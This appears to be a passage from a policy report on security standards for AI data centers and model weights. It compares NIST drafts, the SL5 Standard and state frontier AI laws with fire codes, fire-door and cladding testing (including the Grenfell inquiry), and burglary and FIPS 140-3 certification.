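Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording customers' queries and the model's replies, checking every request even when it comes from inside the network, using chips that keep data isolated during computation, and having a person give final approval to critical actions. The draft also mentions that high-security sites can limit the rate at which data enter and leave. The advice is sensible, but it is written as prose, without numbered controls or thresholds. For example, the draft says that the gateway for customers' requests "should be rigorously monitored and secured", which is too vague for an inspector to enforce.

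The draft is presented as groundwork for later guidelines, and where those guidelines start will matter a good deal. NIST built its supercomputer overlay on the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, adapting 60 controls. The Foundation for American Innovation wants AI data centers to start from the high baseline, and the SL5 Task Force wants them to start from an even stricter one.

The public could comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026. No revised or final version appears to have followed by early December. In late September, NIST also released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments open until November 30. The guide covers building automation and other industrial equipment in general and is separate from the promised work on AI data centers.

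NIST's guidelines are voluntary for private companies, but they often become binding through federal procurement. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the example of SP 800-53, which contractors must implement under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. The firm expects that the final version of the new document may enter contracts in the same way. Unlike a model code adopted by a city, which binds every builder there, a contract binds only companies that want the government as a customer. Most large AI developers probably do, but a developer could in principle decline the contract and ignore the standard.

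### What state law requires

California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI in late 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Illinois became the third state to do so on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words about model weights. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" and how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above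 $500 million in the previous year. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Neither law sets a minimum level of protection or names a standard that the company must meet. Under a similar fire law, a hotel owner would write the hotel's fire rules, post them publicly and then have to obey them. A developer that honestly described weak protection for its weights, and provided it, would probably satisfy this part of the law. But a company breaks the law if it promises strong protection and doesn't deliver it, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Outsiders may find either violation hard to detect, because the company can redact whatever it needs to for its own cybersecurity, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction.

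California and Illinois both require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but they count theft of model weights as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California allows 15 days for the report and Illinois allows 72 hours, though both set a 24-hour limit where lives are in immediate danger. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly studied it, nobody would be hurt at first, and the developer would not have to report the theft under that definition.

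New York's law has substantially the same core requirements, including cybersecurity protections for weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill its legislature passed may have required more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes it as requiring "reasonable" safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards. A court can hold a company to a "reasonable" standard even if the company has promised very little.

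Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. None of this has begun yet. The Act's text starts both the framework and the audits on January 1, 2028. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives January 1, 2027 as the date when developers must protect their weights under the Act, but what begins in 2027 is only the duty to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee.

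### Federal proposals

Several proposals would give the federal government a larger role. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to let agencies start formal standard setting and then hold companies to the resulting standards. That would come closest to the fire system, in which governments give legal force to codes that experts write. IAPS would use agencies' existing powers. It proposes that the Department of Homeland Security include AI data centers in its forthcoming rule on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that federal contracts require incident reports. It cites a significant breach in 2023 that OpenAI did not report to the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Wiley Rein's alert of August 2026 mentions that members of Congress had proposed restrictions and oversight for data centers, but names no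 bill.

California and Illinois can each designate a federal law or guidance document that developers may follow in place of the state's requirements. A NIST standard limited to data center security would probably not qualify, because the federal document must also include incident-reporting rules about as strict as the state's, or stricter.

### How the process compares with fire rulemaking

In the fire code system, separate bodies draft a rule, vote on it and give it legal force. The rules for AI data centers have so far gone through only some of these steps.

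| Text | Who wrote it | Who can comment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFPA's fire code | Committee with a published list of members and interests | Anyone, in two rounds | Law where a government adopts it |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Staff of a nonprofit, with advice from developers, chip providers, data center operators and officials | Anyone, by email | None |
| SP 800-239 | Two NIST authors | Anyone, for 60 days | None yet |
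| State frontier AI laws | Legislatures, but each developer writes its own security practices | No comment stage for the developer's practices | Binding, partly from 2028 |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the kinds of participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, national security leaders, data center operators, chip providers and security researchers. The list doesn't include insurers or representatives of the public, though the consumer seat on NFPA's fire code committee was also empty. The page says there are about 50 participants, while the standard mentions a 100-person technical track.

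The standard names 19 contributors in a list described as unfinished. Four of them worked at Anthropic, and several others ran technology companies. Technical rules need such people, as Justice White argued about the Electrical Code. But the SL5 list doesn't show who argued for or objected to each requirement, whereas an NFPA committee records its votes. If the standard ever determines which chips or racks a data center may buy, manufacturers whose products are excluded will ask the questions that Indian Head asked about plastic conduit.

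Anyone can read both drafts for free, including thieves, which is a problem the writers of fire codes never had. A thief gains little from learning that the doors come in interlocking pairs, but could use the exact limit on outgoing data or the list of commands that need two approvals. The SL5 Standard leaves both for each organization to decide, whether by design or because the work is unfinished. An operator can therefore keep these details secret even though the rule is public, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the operator chose well.

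### What an operator cannot add later

The SL5 Standard deals mainly with security measures that cannot wait until the building is finished, as most security software can. The builder has to plan the shielding before the walls go up, and chip companies need years to add a security feature to a design. Each group of machines with direct access to the weights must fit inside a single facility, which affects how large the site has to be. A vetting program also takes time to set up, because the company needs trained investigators, legal advice in each jurisdiction and staff who have already passed the vetting.

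For this reason the task force doesn't ask developers to operate at SL5 now. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is a bit like running empty pipes through a new building so that the owner can add sprinklers later without opening the ceilings.

According to IAPS, the companies building AI data centers in the United States raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, and they plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. IAPS does not expect these sites to withstand advanced state attackers. Every site that opens before a standard exists becomes an existing building, with the same claim to exemption that timber houses had in London in 1667. Fire codes can exempt old buildings because these gradually disappear and most never have a serious fire. Exempting old data centers is riskier, because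 a thief who wants the weights can look for the oldest site that holds a copy.

The normal pace of writing fire codes would be too slow for the task force's deadline. A two-year process like NFPA's, starting with the March 2026 draft, would produce an approved text in 2028, after builders had poured the concrete for many of the sites it was meant to cover.

### Writing rules before the disaster

Fire codes improved through "burn and learn", but there are good reasons not to secure model weights that way. A city can rebuild after a fire, but a developer can't get a stolen model back. The Baltimore fire was also obvious to everyone, whereas a developer may not notice a theft for months, if ever, so a standards committee might never learn from it. Companies probably won't spend enough on prevention on their own. IAPS argues that they suffer only part of the harm from a breach, and that the rest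 falls on competitors and national security.

The objection is that rules written without experience may require the wrong things. Even RAND's experts could not agree on what SL4 and SL5 require. The SL5 Standard requires companies to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt a model, while acknowledging that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. It also requires large transfers between groups of weight-holding machines to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. If encrypted network links later proved safe enough, developers would have needlessly given up a useful way of training. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws, argues more broadly that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and that lawmakers were right to start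 with mandatory transparency.

The objection is stronger against some measures than others. Spy agencies have built shielded, windowless rooms for decades, and the SL5 Standard bases its construction rules on theirs. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive operation is also an old idea, and the requirement is easy to drop if it doesn't help. Screening training data for hidden attacks has no comparable history. A cautious committee could make the familiar measures mandatory first and leave the new ones as recommendations until someone has tried them.

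IAPS proposes something close to this. Its standard would start with current best practices and become stricter in phases until it could protect against sophisticated state attackers. Governments could refer to it in procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. IAPS wanted NIST's Computer Security Division to write it with NIST's AI center and several defense and security agencies. Staff from that division and that center wrote SP 800-239, so the first part of the plan may have begun.

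A baseline of current practice is easier to agree on, and companies can apply it to sites they already run. But phasing in rules works better for software and staff procedures than for walls and chips. If the first phase required only today's practices, a data center finished in 2027 could comply fully and still be impossible to upgrade to the top level in 2029. The first phase would need to include a few construction rules from the final phase, such as space and structural support for shielded racks. These would add little cost compared with rebuilding, though some owners would pay for protection they never used, as some did under NFPA's single table of sprinkler pipe sizes.

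## Fire tests, ratings and the laboratories that give them

A building code can require a 90-minute fire door only because laboratories agree on how to test one. That agreement lets an inspector check a door by reading the rating marked on it. The SL5 Standard's 100-decibel rule for shielded racks allows a similar check. Fire testing took decades to become dependable, and some manufacturers have still cheated on the tests.

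### One door, from the furnace to the stairwell

A manufacturer that wants to sell doors for the hotel's exit stair sends a laboratory a complete assembly, including the frame, hinges and latch. Testing the door panel alone would prove little, because doors often fail at the edges, where flames come through after the panel warps and the latch slips out. Technicians install the assembly in a wall that closes off one side of a gas furnace.

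They then light the burners and raise the temperature along a fixed curve. In UL 10C, the American door test that NFPA's fire code cites, they also keep the pressure in the upper part of the furnace slightly higher than in the room outside, because hot gas in a burning room pushes out through the gaps at the top of a door. An older American test did not require this and was easier to pass.

To pass, the door must stay latched in its frame, and no hole may open through it. No flames may appear on the cool side during the first half hour, and only limited flaming after that. For all but the shortest ratings, the technicians finish by turning a fire hose on the hot side, which knocks down a door that the fire has reduced to a brittle shell. European laboratories skip this step. American fire doors usually carry ratings of 20, 45, 60 or 90 minutes, or three hours, so a door that could last 100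 minutes is rated at 90.

The test destroys the sample, so the door installed in the hotel is not the one that was tested. The laboratory's listing therefore specifies the construction that passed, including the largest permitted size and the types of latch and glass. An inspector from the laboratory visits the factory unannounced, usually several times a year, and compares the doors on the production line with the listing. If they differ, the laboratory can stop the manufacturer from using its label. The label is a small plate that gives the rating, generally on the hinge edge of the door, where painters often paint over it.

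The International Building Code sets door ratings in a table. A stair with two-hour walls needs 90-minute doors, and a stair with one-hour walls needs 60-minute doors. The door can have a shorter rating than the wall partly because people rarely stack furniture against a doorway, so less fuel burns next to it.

### The standard heating curve

Furnaces around the world follow nearly the same curve. The international version has a formula:

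T = 20 + 345 log₁₀(8t + 1)

Here t is the number of minutes since the test started and T is the furnace temperature in degrees Celsius. At 60 minutes, 8t + 1 is 481, whose logarithm is about 2.682. Multiplying by 345 gives 925, and adding the starting temperature of 20 gives about 945°C.

| Minutes | Furnace temperature (°C) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 576 |
| 30 | 842 |
| 60 | 945 |
| 90 | 1,006 |
| 120 | 1,049 |
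| 240 | 1,153 |

Sixty percent of the furnace's temperature rise in the first hour comes in the first five minutes. After that, each doubling of the time adds only about 104°C. A wall rated for two hours therefore has to withstand temperatures not much higher than a one-hour wall does, but for twice as long.

American standards define their curve by a list of temperatures instead of a formula, and the curve is slightly cooler at one hour: 1,700°F (927°C). UL Research Institutes' *Our History* traces this curve to a study of building columns that Underwriters Laboratories began around 1910 with the Factory Mutual insurers, the National Bureau of Standards and the standards body ASTM. They published the study in 1919.

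### What the minutes mean

A door with a 90-minute rating may hold for more or less than 90 minutes in a hotel fire, because a real fire depends on the fuel and the air supply. A room full of upholstered furniture can pass 900°C much sooner than the test furnace does, whereas a fire in a nearly empty room may burn out in twenty minutes. Technicians keep the furnace burning by feeding it gas. Engineers also settled on the curve before anyone had systematically measured fires in rooms. Simon Ingberg of the National Bureau of Standards began doing that in the 1920s by burning furnished rooms and comparing the fires with the curve.

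A fire rating is a ranking based on one standard test fire. A 90-minute door outlasts a 45-minute door in the test furnace and will probably outlast it in a hotel fire too, though not necessarily by 45 minutes. The rating also doesn't help if a guest has propped the door open.

For ranking products, it matters more that the test fire is the same every time than that it is realistic. Two laboratories can then burn the same design and expect similar results, and a company that fails can see what it has to fix. But a manufacturer can also prepare for a published temperature curve, and it usually chooses the sample and pays the laboratory. Fire testers have therefore always had an intelligent opponent in their own client, which makes the history of fire testing more relevant to security than it first appears. People who test safes and chips have to worry about the attacker as well.

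### How Underwriters Laboratories handled its clients

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) got its first funding from fire insurers, who did not sell the products it tested. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, had inspected wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The following year, two regional insurers' organizations gave him modest support to open a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment. Merrill ran the first test on March 24, 1894. The insurers had to pay when bad wiring burned a building down, so they had no reason to want lenient tests.

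William Robinson, a sprinkler engineer, soon joined Merrill, and the laboratory incorporated in 1901. In 1903 it published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors in places such as warehouses and schools. ULSE, the organization that now writes UL's standards, reports in *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023) that the standard is still active.

Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' money and paid for a much larger laboratory, but the laboratory's customers now wanted their products to pass. A laboratory can charge the same for a test whether the product passes or fails, but only a product that passes brings in fees for labels and factory inspections year after year.

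UL had several defenses against this temptation. It operated as a nonprofit for most of the twentieth century, so no shareholders gained from a generous result. It also brought in outsiders through a council of experts. UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Taps Into Council Expertise to Pursue Safety Mission* describes the council's first meeting, on June 8, 1911, which resolved that rubber-covered wire was acceptable only if it had met UL's Label Service. Separate fire and electrical councils still meet, with members from regulators, universities and industry. Technical committees of manufacturers, officials, academics and others now write the standards, so a test engineer cannot quietly relax the criteria for a good customer.

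UL also benefited from the demand for its label. According to ULSE, for example, building codes in nearly every state now require smoke alarms certified to UL's standard. A manufacturer whose product failed a required test could not easily sell it until it passed. UL also had many clients, so losing any one of them would not have ruined it.

In 2012, the nonprofit moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company that it owned. A second reorganization produced the three present organizations, which took their current names in 2022. UL Research Institutes does research and UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) writes standards, both as nonprofits, while UL Solutions sells testing and certification. ULSE says it separated from the original nonprofit in 2021.

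Separating these jobs means that the people who set the pass mark no longer work for the company that sells the test. But ULSE, which writes the standards, still has a stake in the commercial success of one of the laboratories that test to them. It sold shares in UL Solutions to the public in 2024 but kept control of the company. UL Solutions also has outside shareholders now, who presumably want it to grow. Its label is worth money only as long as people trust it, which gives even a profit-seeking laboratory a reason to be strict. However, a strict laboratory can lose a client within a month, years before lenient testing would wear away trust in its label.

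### Foam plastics and the wrong tests

In the 1940s, Albert Steiner of UL developed a test of how fast flames travel along a surface. Technicians fix the material to the ceiling of a 25-foot tunnel, light a gas flame at one end and record how far the fire spreads. They then score the material on a scale where asbestos-cement board is 0 and red oak is 100. The test worked reasonably well for wood and fiberboard.

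Foam plastics became widely used as insulation after the Second World War, and manufacturers tested them in the same tunnel. But some foams melt and drop away from the ceiling before the flame can travel along them, which gives them a misleadingly good rating. A foam could score as well as some of the safest materials and still set an ordinary room ablaze within minutes if the builder left it exposed. Manufacturers also relied on a much smaller test, in which a technician laid a strip of foam a few inches long flat on a wire mesh and held a burner to one end. If the flame died before reaching a mark, the manufacturer could advertise the foam as "self-extinguishing".

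In 1973, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the plastics industry's trade association and 26 companies of presenting polyurethane and polystyrene foams as far safer than they were, based on tests that did not predict how the foams behaved in real fires. It made the same accusation against ASTM, which had published the tests. The trade magazine Materials Engineering reported the news that August in *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973).

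The companies settled in 1974 without admitting that they had broken the law. Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974), an article in a magazine for building officials, noted that the settlement called for a hazard alert to people who used the products. Manufacturers had to drop terms such as "non-burning" and "self-extinguishing" and print beside any flame-spread number a notice that the number did not reflect the hazard in an actual fire. They also agreed to spend $5 million on research into the fire behavior of foams. The FTC was also considering a general rule, and Federal Trade Commission's *Flammability of Plastics* (1974), an October notice, extended the time for submitting evidence for a public hearing.

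The fault lay in applying a test designed for another kind of material to foam, then describing the results in words that a builder would take literally. The foam tests were repeatable and had published criteria, and the complaint did not depend on anyone having faked a result. American codes later required most foam insulation to have a covering that could protect it for 15 minutes, such as half-inch plasterboard, unless a larger test showed that it was safe without one. Security committees could easily make the same mistake by applying a test for ordinary servers to AI clusters, because using an existing test will always be cheaper than designing a new one and a pass will be just as useful in advertising.

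### Arconic and the Grenfell Tower panels

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of flats in London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The tower's cladding panels had 3 millimeters of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminum. A public inquiry concluded that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. In its final report, in September 2024, the inquiry found that "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a very significant reason the tower was clad in such materials, as Cuffe reported for Inside Housing.

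The panels, called Reynobond 55 PE, came from Arconic, whose factory is in France. Fabricators could rivet them flat to a frame or fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, which hang on hidden rails. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) covers two decades of tests on the product.

In 1997, a British laboratory tested an earlier Arconic panel with a slightly different plastic core. The panel received Class 0, then one of the best British grades for a surface's reaction to fire. The laboratory stated in its report that the results applied only to the specimens it had tested. Arconic still used that kind of evidence to sell other panels. In July 2006, its British sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues by email that the old certificate did not cover Reynobond 55 PE. He admitted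 the company had been giving customers certificates for the wrong products to see if that would keep them happy.

The next day, a colleague told Southgate that Arconic had ordered new tests, but they were for two other panels. One of those panels did well, and Claude Wehrle, another employee on the original email, later argued that Reynobond 55 PE should do at least as well because it had thicker aluminum and proportionally less plastic. The inquiry did not accept this argument, because a test result for one product does not automatically apply to another. It also found no sign that anyone at Arconic had analyzed the difference between the panels at the time.

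Arconic had already tested the right product. In December 2004, a French laboratory, CSTB, put the riveted and cassette versions separately through a European test in which a single gas burner heats a corner of cladding. The grade normally comes from the average of three specimens. If the average is too poor, the laboratory can test two more, discard the best and worst of the five, and use the other three. The cassettes burned much more fiercely than the riveted version.

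Arconic did not give the cassette result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), the private body that certified the panels for the British market. In its January 2008 certificate, the BBA treated the product as Class 0. In April 2014, Arconic sent this certificate to Grenfell's cladding contractor, which passed it to the main contractor and the architects. The inquiry concluded that, from 2005 until after the fire, Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger of the cassettes.

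### Celotex, Kingspan and their certifiers

Most of the insulation behind the panels was Celotex RS5000. To market it for tall buildings, Celotex needed to pass a large-scale British test in which technicians build a complete section of wall more than eight meters high and light a fire at its foot. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that had been private since 1997, ran the test. An attempt in early 2014 failed. The second wall also contained two sets of fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards, in positions that helped it pass, and BRE's report didn't mention them. Celotex then advertised the insulation for buildings above 18 meters. The inquiry found that Celotex had "embarked on a dishonest scheme to mislead its customers", as The Independent quoted it, and that BRE had been complicit.

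A competitor, Kingspan, had already shown how profitable this market could be. The tower contained only a small amount of its K15 insulation, but the inquiry examined it because Kingspan's methods had encouraged others. Kingspan passed the large test in 2005 with one particular wall, then claimed that K15 was suitable for tall buildings in general. One test can't establish that, because a wall with a different panel or cavity burns differently. In 2006 Kingspan changed the product but kept using the old result, even after walls containing the new version did very badly in further tests.

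Stricter checkers might have rejected any of these claims. The inquiry found that BRE had let its commercial interests weaken its work and had advised manufacturers on how to pass. It also found that the BBA had not managed the conflict between keeping its customers and judging them rigorously. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, also issued certificates and accepted manufacturers' wording too readily. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the certifiers, relied too much on their candor. By then, certificates had become what the inquiry called "a powerful marketing tool", and manufacturers could buy them from bodies that wanted their business.

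In response to the final report, Arconic denied that it had misled any certifier, customer or member of the public, or concealed information from them. Kingspan acknowledged unacceptable past failings in part of its British insulation business, but stressed that the inquiry had not found that they caused the tragedy. Celotex said that tests it commissioned after the fire showed that the wall system in its marketing literature was safe. The BBA had told the inquiry that Arconic withheld test results from it, and the inquiry agreed, but a certifier isn't much use if its checks work only when manufacturers are honest.

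The evidence from Arconic is incomplete because three current or former employees living in France and Germany, including Wehrle, refused to testify. They cited a French law against giving commercial information to foreign proceedings, though the French government thought the law did not apply. The inquiry had their written statements and emails, and considered the documents clear enough. The Metropolitan Police had about 180 officers and staff working on a criminal investigation in February 2026, according to the UK government's *Government cracks down on unsafe and unregulated building products*.

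### British reform, nine years on

The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator, instead of the commercial bodies, assess products and issue the certificates. It also recommended that each certificate include the test results behind it, and that the manufacturer have to give the regulator the product's full testing history.

The government accepted the aim but not the method. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) explains that a regulator that tested and certified products would have a new conflict of interest. If a certified product later burned, the regulator would presumably have to investigate its own decision. The *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), instead proposes that private laboratories and certifiers carry on under new rules. Each would need a license from the national regulator for construction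 products and would have a legal duty to act in the public interest. The regulator would also oversee UKAS. The ministry also plans to set up public testing facilities, partly so that enforcement officers can commission their own tests.

Under the plan, a manufacturer that wants a certificate would have to disclose which tests it has done and share anything that might affect the certificate's validity. The regulator could demand test information on any product. The disclosure requirement would have covered Arconic's 2004 cassette test. A company willing to lie might still have left the test out, but it would have broken a specific law, and the laboratory in France had its own copy of the results.

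In the white paper, the ministry also estimates that current British regulations, which grew out of European rules meant to ease trade, cover only about 37 percent of the construction products market. The regulator cannot act on the remaining products, even when a problem is known. The ministry therefore wants a general safety requirement for every product without a designated standard. In February 2026, it aimed to introduce regulations for this by the end of the year and bring them into force in late 2027. By September, the government said only that it would introduce them "when Parliamentary time allows".

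Both of the inquiry's main recommendations on testing were still in progress in September 2026. The UK government counted 9 of 28 recommendations for the construction industry as complete. It has since published its response to the white paper consultation, but licensing the laboratories still depends on new legislation. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) lists September 30, 2028 as the target date for certification reform, more than eleven years after the fire.

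Enforcement has changed faster than the law on testing. Britain had no national regulator for construction products until the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) took on the job in 2021, and the ministry describes enforcement before then as virtually absent. The OPSS page *National regulation* reports unannounced inspections in 2024 and 2025 of factories that make heat-soaked toughened glass. OPSS had received intelligence of systemic failures there, and it found marked improvements after its visits. American laboratories have inspected fire-door factories in much the same way for a century.

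### A tester that can afford to fail a client

Arconic's panels and the hotel's door both went through repeatable tests with published criteria. But the door's laboratory compares later production with the sample it burned, while the BBA depended on Arconic to tell it about a bad result. BRE's customers also had more power over it than most of UL's had over UL. When one manufacturer provides much of a laboratory's business and can easily take it elsewhere, it takes unusual courage for an engineer to fail that manufacturer's product.

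A laboratory that tested equipment for secure AI data centers would start in a worse position than UL did. UL could serve thousands of manufacturers, whose products ranged from wire to fire doors. Only a few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and not many more develop frontier models, so losing one client could threaten the laboratory's survival. A license helps because the laboratory then risks its whole business if it is lenient but only one client if it is strict. It would help more if someone other than the manufacturer paid, as the insurers did in 1894. Data center operators or governments could do so now.

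The SL5 Standard requires buyers to test a sample of delivered chips, so the manufacturer cannot prepare a special sample, as Celotex did with its wall. But each buyer would have to repeat the tests, and many would lack the equipment. Several buyers could share a laboratory and send it chips picked at random from their deliveries.

Disclosure is harder to copy from fire safety. An architect should see every fire test a panel has failed, but a public record of the attacks that worked on a chip would help thieves. The British plan gives certifiers and the regulator more information about failed tests than it requires on the product's label. A security standard could likewise require a chip maker to give its full testing history, under a duty of secrecy, to the certifier and to any operator about to buy the chip, while everyone else sees only the rating.

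## Testing how long equipment resists an attacker

For decades, laboratories have rated how well safes and doors resist burglars. These tests use people with tools instead of a furnace, but the results are still measured in minutes. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) lists the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack as the main factors in whether a break-in succeeds in a given time. A laboratory can specify the tools and the number of attackers in writing, but the sophistication depends on the people it employs.

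### How a laboratory attacks a safe or a door

The American standard for burglary-resistant safes is UL 687. UL published the current edition, *Burglary-Resistant Safes*, in 2011 and reaffirmed it in 2020. One of its best-known classes is TL-30. As American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* explains, two testers get 30 minutes of net working time to break in. They can use all the tools allowed for the lower TL-15 class, plus power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, they succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face.

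An ordinary TL-30 rating covers only the front of a safe, so a burglar who can turn the safe around can attack sides that nobody tested. Protecting against this requires a class ending in X6, which covers all six sides. UL (2009) lists ten classes, up to TXTL-60X6, which covers torches and explosives as well as tools.

The British standard LPS 1175 covers doors, walls, fences, cabinets and other barriers. BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020) is free to read, including the tool lists. Each rating has a letter for the tool kit and a number for the minutes of delay. A C5 door, for example, holds for five minutes against one person with kit C. Five of the eight kits show the range:

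| Kit | Attackers | Maximum weight of tools per attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Screwdriver, pliers, fishing line |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | Crowbar, small axe, gas torch |
| E | 1 | 25 kg | Sledgehammer, cordless grinder |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | Pickaxe, more powerful saws |
| H | 2 | 25 kg | Oxyacetylene cutter, concrete chainsaw |

The manufacturer has to give the laboratory drawings that show every weld and reinforcement. The testers look for weak points, try out methods if they need to, and then use the ones they expect to work fastest. They choose the door sizes likely to be weakest and install the door as loosely as the instructions allow. The clock runs only while someone is using a tool on the door. For a ten-minute rating, the whole attempt, including rests and tool changes, can last up to half an hour. The door fails if the testers can push a body-sized oval block,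 measuring 400 by 225 millimeters, through it.

A thief, unlike a fire, can read the standard. These rules address much of this problem because the testers have read it too, and they know the product better than most burglars would. The trade magazine Counter Terror Business notes that an earlier version of LPS 1175 assumed intruders would have full knowledge of the product. UL describes a similar ATM test in which two testers first studied the lock and hinges from the inside, because some break-ins are inside jobs.

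BRE Global publishes the tools and the list of approved products, but the drawings and the record of each attack stay with the laboratory and its client. The manufacturer must also keep the rating off the side that an attacker would see, so a burglar who has looked up what C5 means cannot use the marking on a door to choose more powerful tools.

The rating doesn't cover attacks with explosives, vehicles or chemicals, or most electronic tampering. A third attacker might also halve the time the equipment resists. Because fire codes require extinguishers, an intruder will usually find one nearby. BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry* describes a related BRE standard with an optional mark for products that resist a blow from a fire extinguisher.

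A better team may also find a faster way in than the testers did. ESSA's *Burglary Standard Concepts*, a white paper based on more than 50 burglary standards, describes one category of standards that uses machines for tests such as striking the product a set number of times. A machine should give more consistent results than a person, but a person can notice that a hinge looks weak. LPS 1175 relies on testers' judgment, which makes its results somewhat less consistent. A client could also influence that judgment, and BRE Global belongs to the same group as the laboratory that the Grenfell inquiry criticized.

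### Break-ins that nobody notices

A thief who steals cash from a safe usually doesn't care if the owner finds a hole in it the next morning. Someone who wants to copy model weights or plant a device in a server would much rather leave no trace. The US government has separate ratings for this. DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* gives three times for a Class 5 container, the strongest type in production:

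- 10 minutes against forced entry.
- 30 minutes against covert entry, which the user would not notice but a trained inspector would.
- 20 hours against surreptitious entry, which even the inspector would miss.

Class 6 containers, which typically hold classified documents, have the same covert and surreptitious ratings but no forced-entry requirement. The government apparently considers the theft of documents more serious when it goes undetected.

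Some Class 5 containers are made for computers, so a rating for AI racks would have a precedent. But a rack needs openings for power, network cables and cooling, and a laboratory would have to test it with all of them in place. The laboratory would also need to redefine a successful entry. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a test for home gun safes whose top level allows a hole of at most two square inches. A gun can't be removed through a hole that small, but a thief attacking a server may only need room for a probe.

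### Cryptographic modules and FIPS 140-3

The closest equivalent in computing is FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, which are the parts of a product that encrypt data and hold the keys. The standard has four levels. Level 1 mainly requires approved algorithms that work correctly. Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering, such as seals that break. A Level 3 device must also erase its keys when someone opens its cover, and a Level 4 device must detect attacks from any direction and survive extremes of voltage and temperature. Encryption Consulting notes that FIPS 140-3 also introduced testing at the higher levels against non-invasive attacks, which read signals from a device without opening it.

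The manufacturer submits the module, its design documents and usually its source code to an accredited private laboratory, and pays for the tests. A validation program run by NIST and its Canadian partner then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The SL5 Standard relies on this system when it requires encryptors on links between sites to have at least Level 3 validation.

The review is slow. An Amazon security module for data center servers spent at least 377 days on NIST's list, 329 of them waiting for the review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. An Intel network module took at least 341 days. These figures exclude the laboratory's testing. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* estimates 18 to 30 months for the whole process, though Keyfactor sells security products and has a reason to urge customers to start early. The queue shrank from 244 modules on July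 24, 2026 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*) to 181 on November 30 (NIST's *Modules In Process List*).

Security patches create another problem besides the delay, because the certificate applies only to the exact version that the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* explains that if the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the new version is not validated, while the old version keeps its validation. A government agency may therefore have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one, which NIST calls a dilemma. In fire safety, the equivalent would be a manufacturer losing its listing by repairing a defective door, while the defective door remained approved.

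Patches for publicly listed vulnerabilities have a faster route to certification. *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, written by the testing laboratory atsec under the previous version of the standard, describes the procedure. The laboratory repeats the relevant tests, NIST waives its fee, and the certificate keeps its old expiry date. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) also includes a route for such vulnerabilities. Even so, the customer must either wait for the laboratory and the reviewers or run uncertified software.

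### Common Criteria and the price of an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard, covers a wider range of products, including smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer writes a "security target" describing what the product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory checks the design and documents, tests the product and looks for vulnerabilities. A national agency then reviews the work and issues a certificate, which many other countries accept, at least for the lower levels of evaluation. A demanding evaluation can take more than a year. As with FIPS, the certificate covers one version, and the manufacturer needs the agency's agreement to extend it to a patched one.

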